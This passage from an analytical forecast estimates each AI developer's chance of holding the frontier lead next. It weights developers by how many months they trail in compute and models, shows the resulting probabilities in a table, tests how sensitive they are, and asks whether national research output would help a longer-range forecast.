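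OpenAI and Anthropic are level on recent models. Google reached its best score about a month after OpenAI first reached the same score. The forecast uses July ECI gaps for Meta, SpaceXAI and Moonshot (the best Chinese developer).

Each developer then gets a weight that halves for every two months it is behind. The halving time is a guess, though it fits the record, in which developers seven months behind have never taken the lead. Dividing a developer's weight by the sum of all the weights gives its probability of being the next leader.

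The forecast gives newcomers a fixed 3% chance of holding first place. One new leader in six years works out to about a 17% chance per year, but a new leader would be in first place on a given day perhaps a third of the time, which lowers the chance to 5 or 6%. The forecast reduces this to 3% because competing now costs billions of dollars a quarter. It doesn't list volunteer projects separately, because the hobbyists who the leaked Google memo predicted would win are still far from the frontier.

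| Developer | Months behind, compute | Months behind, models | Chance, compute only | Chance, equal weight | Chance, models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 32% | 32% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 0.6 | 0 | 26% | 29% | 31% |
| Google | 0.6 | 1 | 26% | 24% | 22% |
| Meta | 3.7 | 7 | 9% | 5% | 3% |
| SpaceXAI | 7.0 | 7 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Best Chinese developer | 9.6 | 4 | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Newcomers | – | – | 3% | 3% | 3% |

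(Some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

With equal weight on compute and models, OpenAI is the favourite at 32%, barely ahead of Anthropic. The weight on compute mainly affects the developers behind the top three, because the three leaders now have similar amounts of compute. If compute counts for less, the leaders keep most of their share, while Chinese developers rise from 1% to 8% and Meta falls from 9% to 3%.

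Other choices affect the forecast as much. If the weights halve every four months instead of every two, the chance that a developer outside the top three wins rises from 14% to 28%. If Anthropic's fleet again grows faster than OpenAI's in 2027, Anthropic becomes the favourite. No reasonable version of the forecast gives any developer much more than a one-in-three chance, whereas traders forecasting a year ahead have often given their favourite more than 50%.

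### What a research count would add

Counting papers would add almost nothing to the forecast for December 2027. Multiplying the Chinese weight by 2.4, the lower estimate of China's lead in papers, would raise the best Chinese developer's chance from 3% to 7%. But this would count the same strength twice, because the forecast already includes Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models, which reflect their researchers' ability. A national count also can't help choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, since all three are American for this purpose.

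A forecast for 2036 would have much less evidence to use, because by then today's chips will be obsolete, the lead will have changed hands many times, and the winner may be a company that doesn't exist yet. Forecasting the country makes more sense than forecasting the company. A count of national research output could help with that, because trained researchers and strong universities last longer than chips.

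How much a country's research output helps predict the next leader depends mostly on chips. Suppose there is an even chance that China will have as much computing power as the United States by 2036. A forecaster who ignores research might give China a 35% chance of leading if it catches up in computing power and 10% if it doesn't, or about 23% overall. If China's research output led the forecaster to raise the first number to 50% and leave the second unchanged, the overall chance would be 30%, about seven percentage points higher.

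Even that may be generous. The 2019 forecast that China would overtake the United States in highly cited papers was roughly right, but American developers still lead seven years later. By 2036, AI agents may also do much of the research, in which case a country's research capacity would depend partly on its supply of chips.
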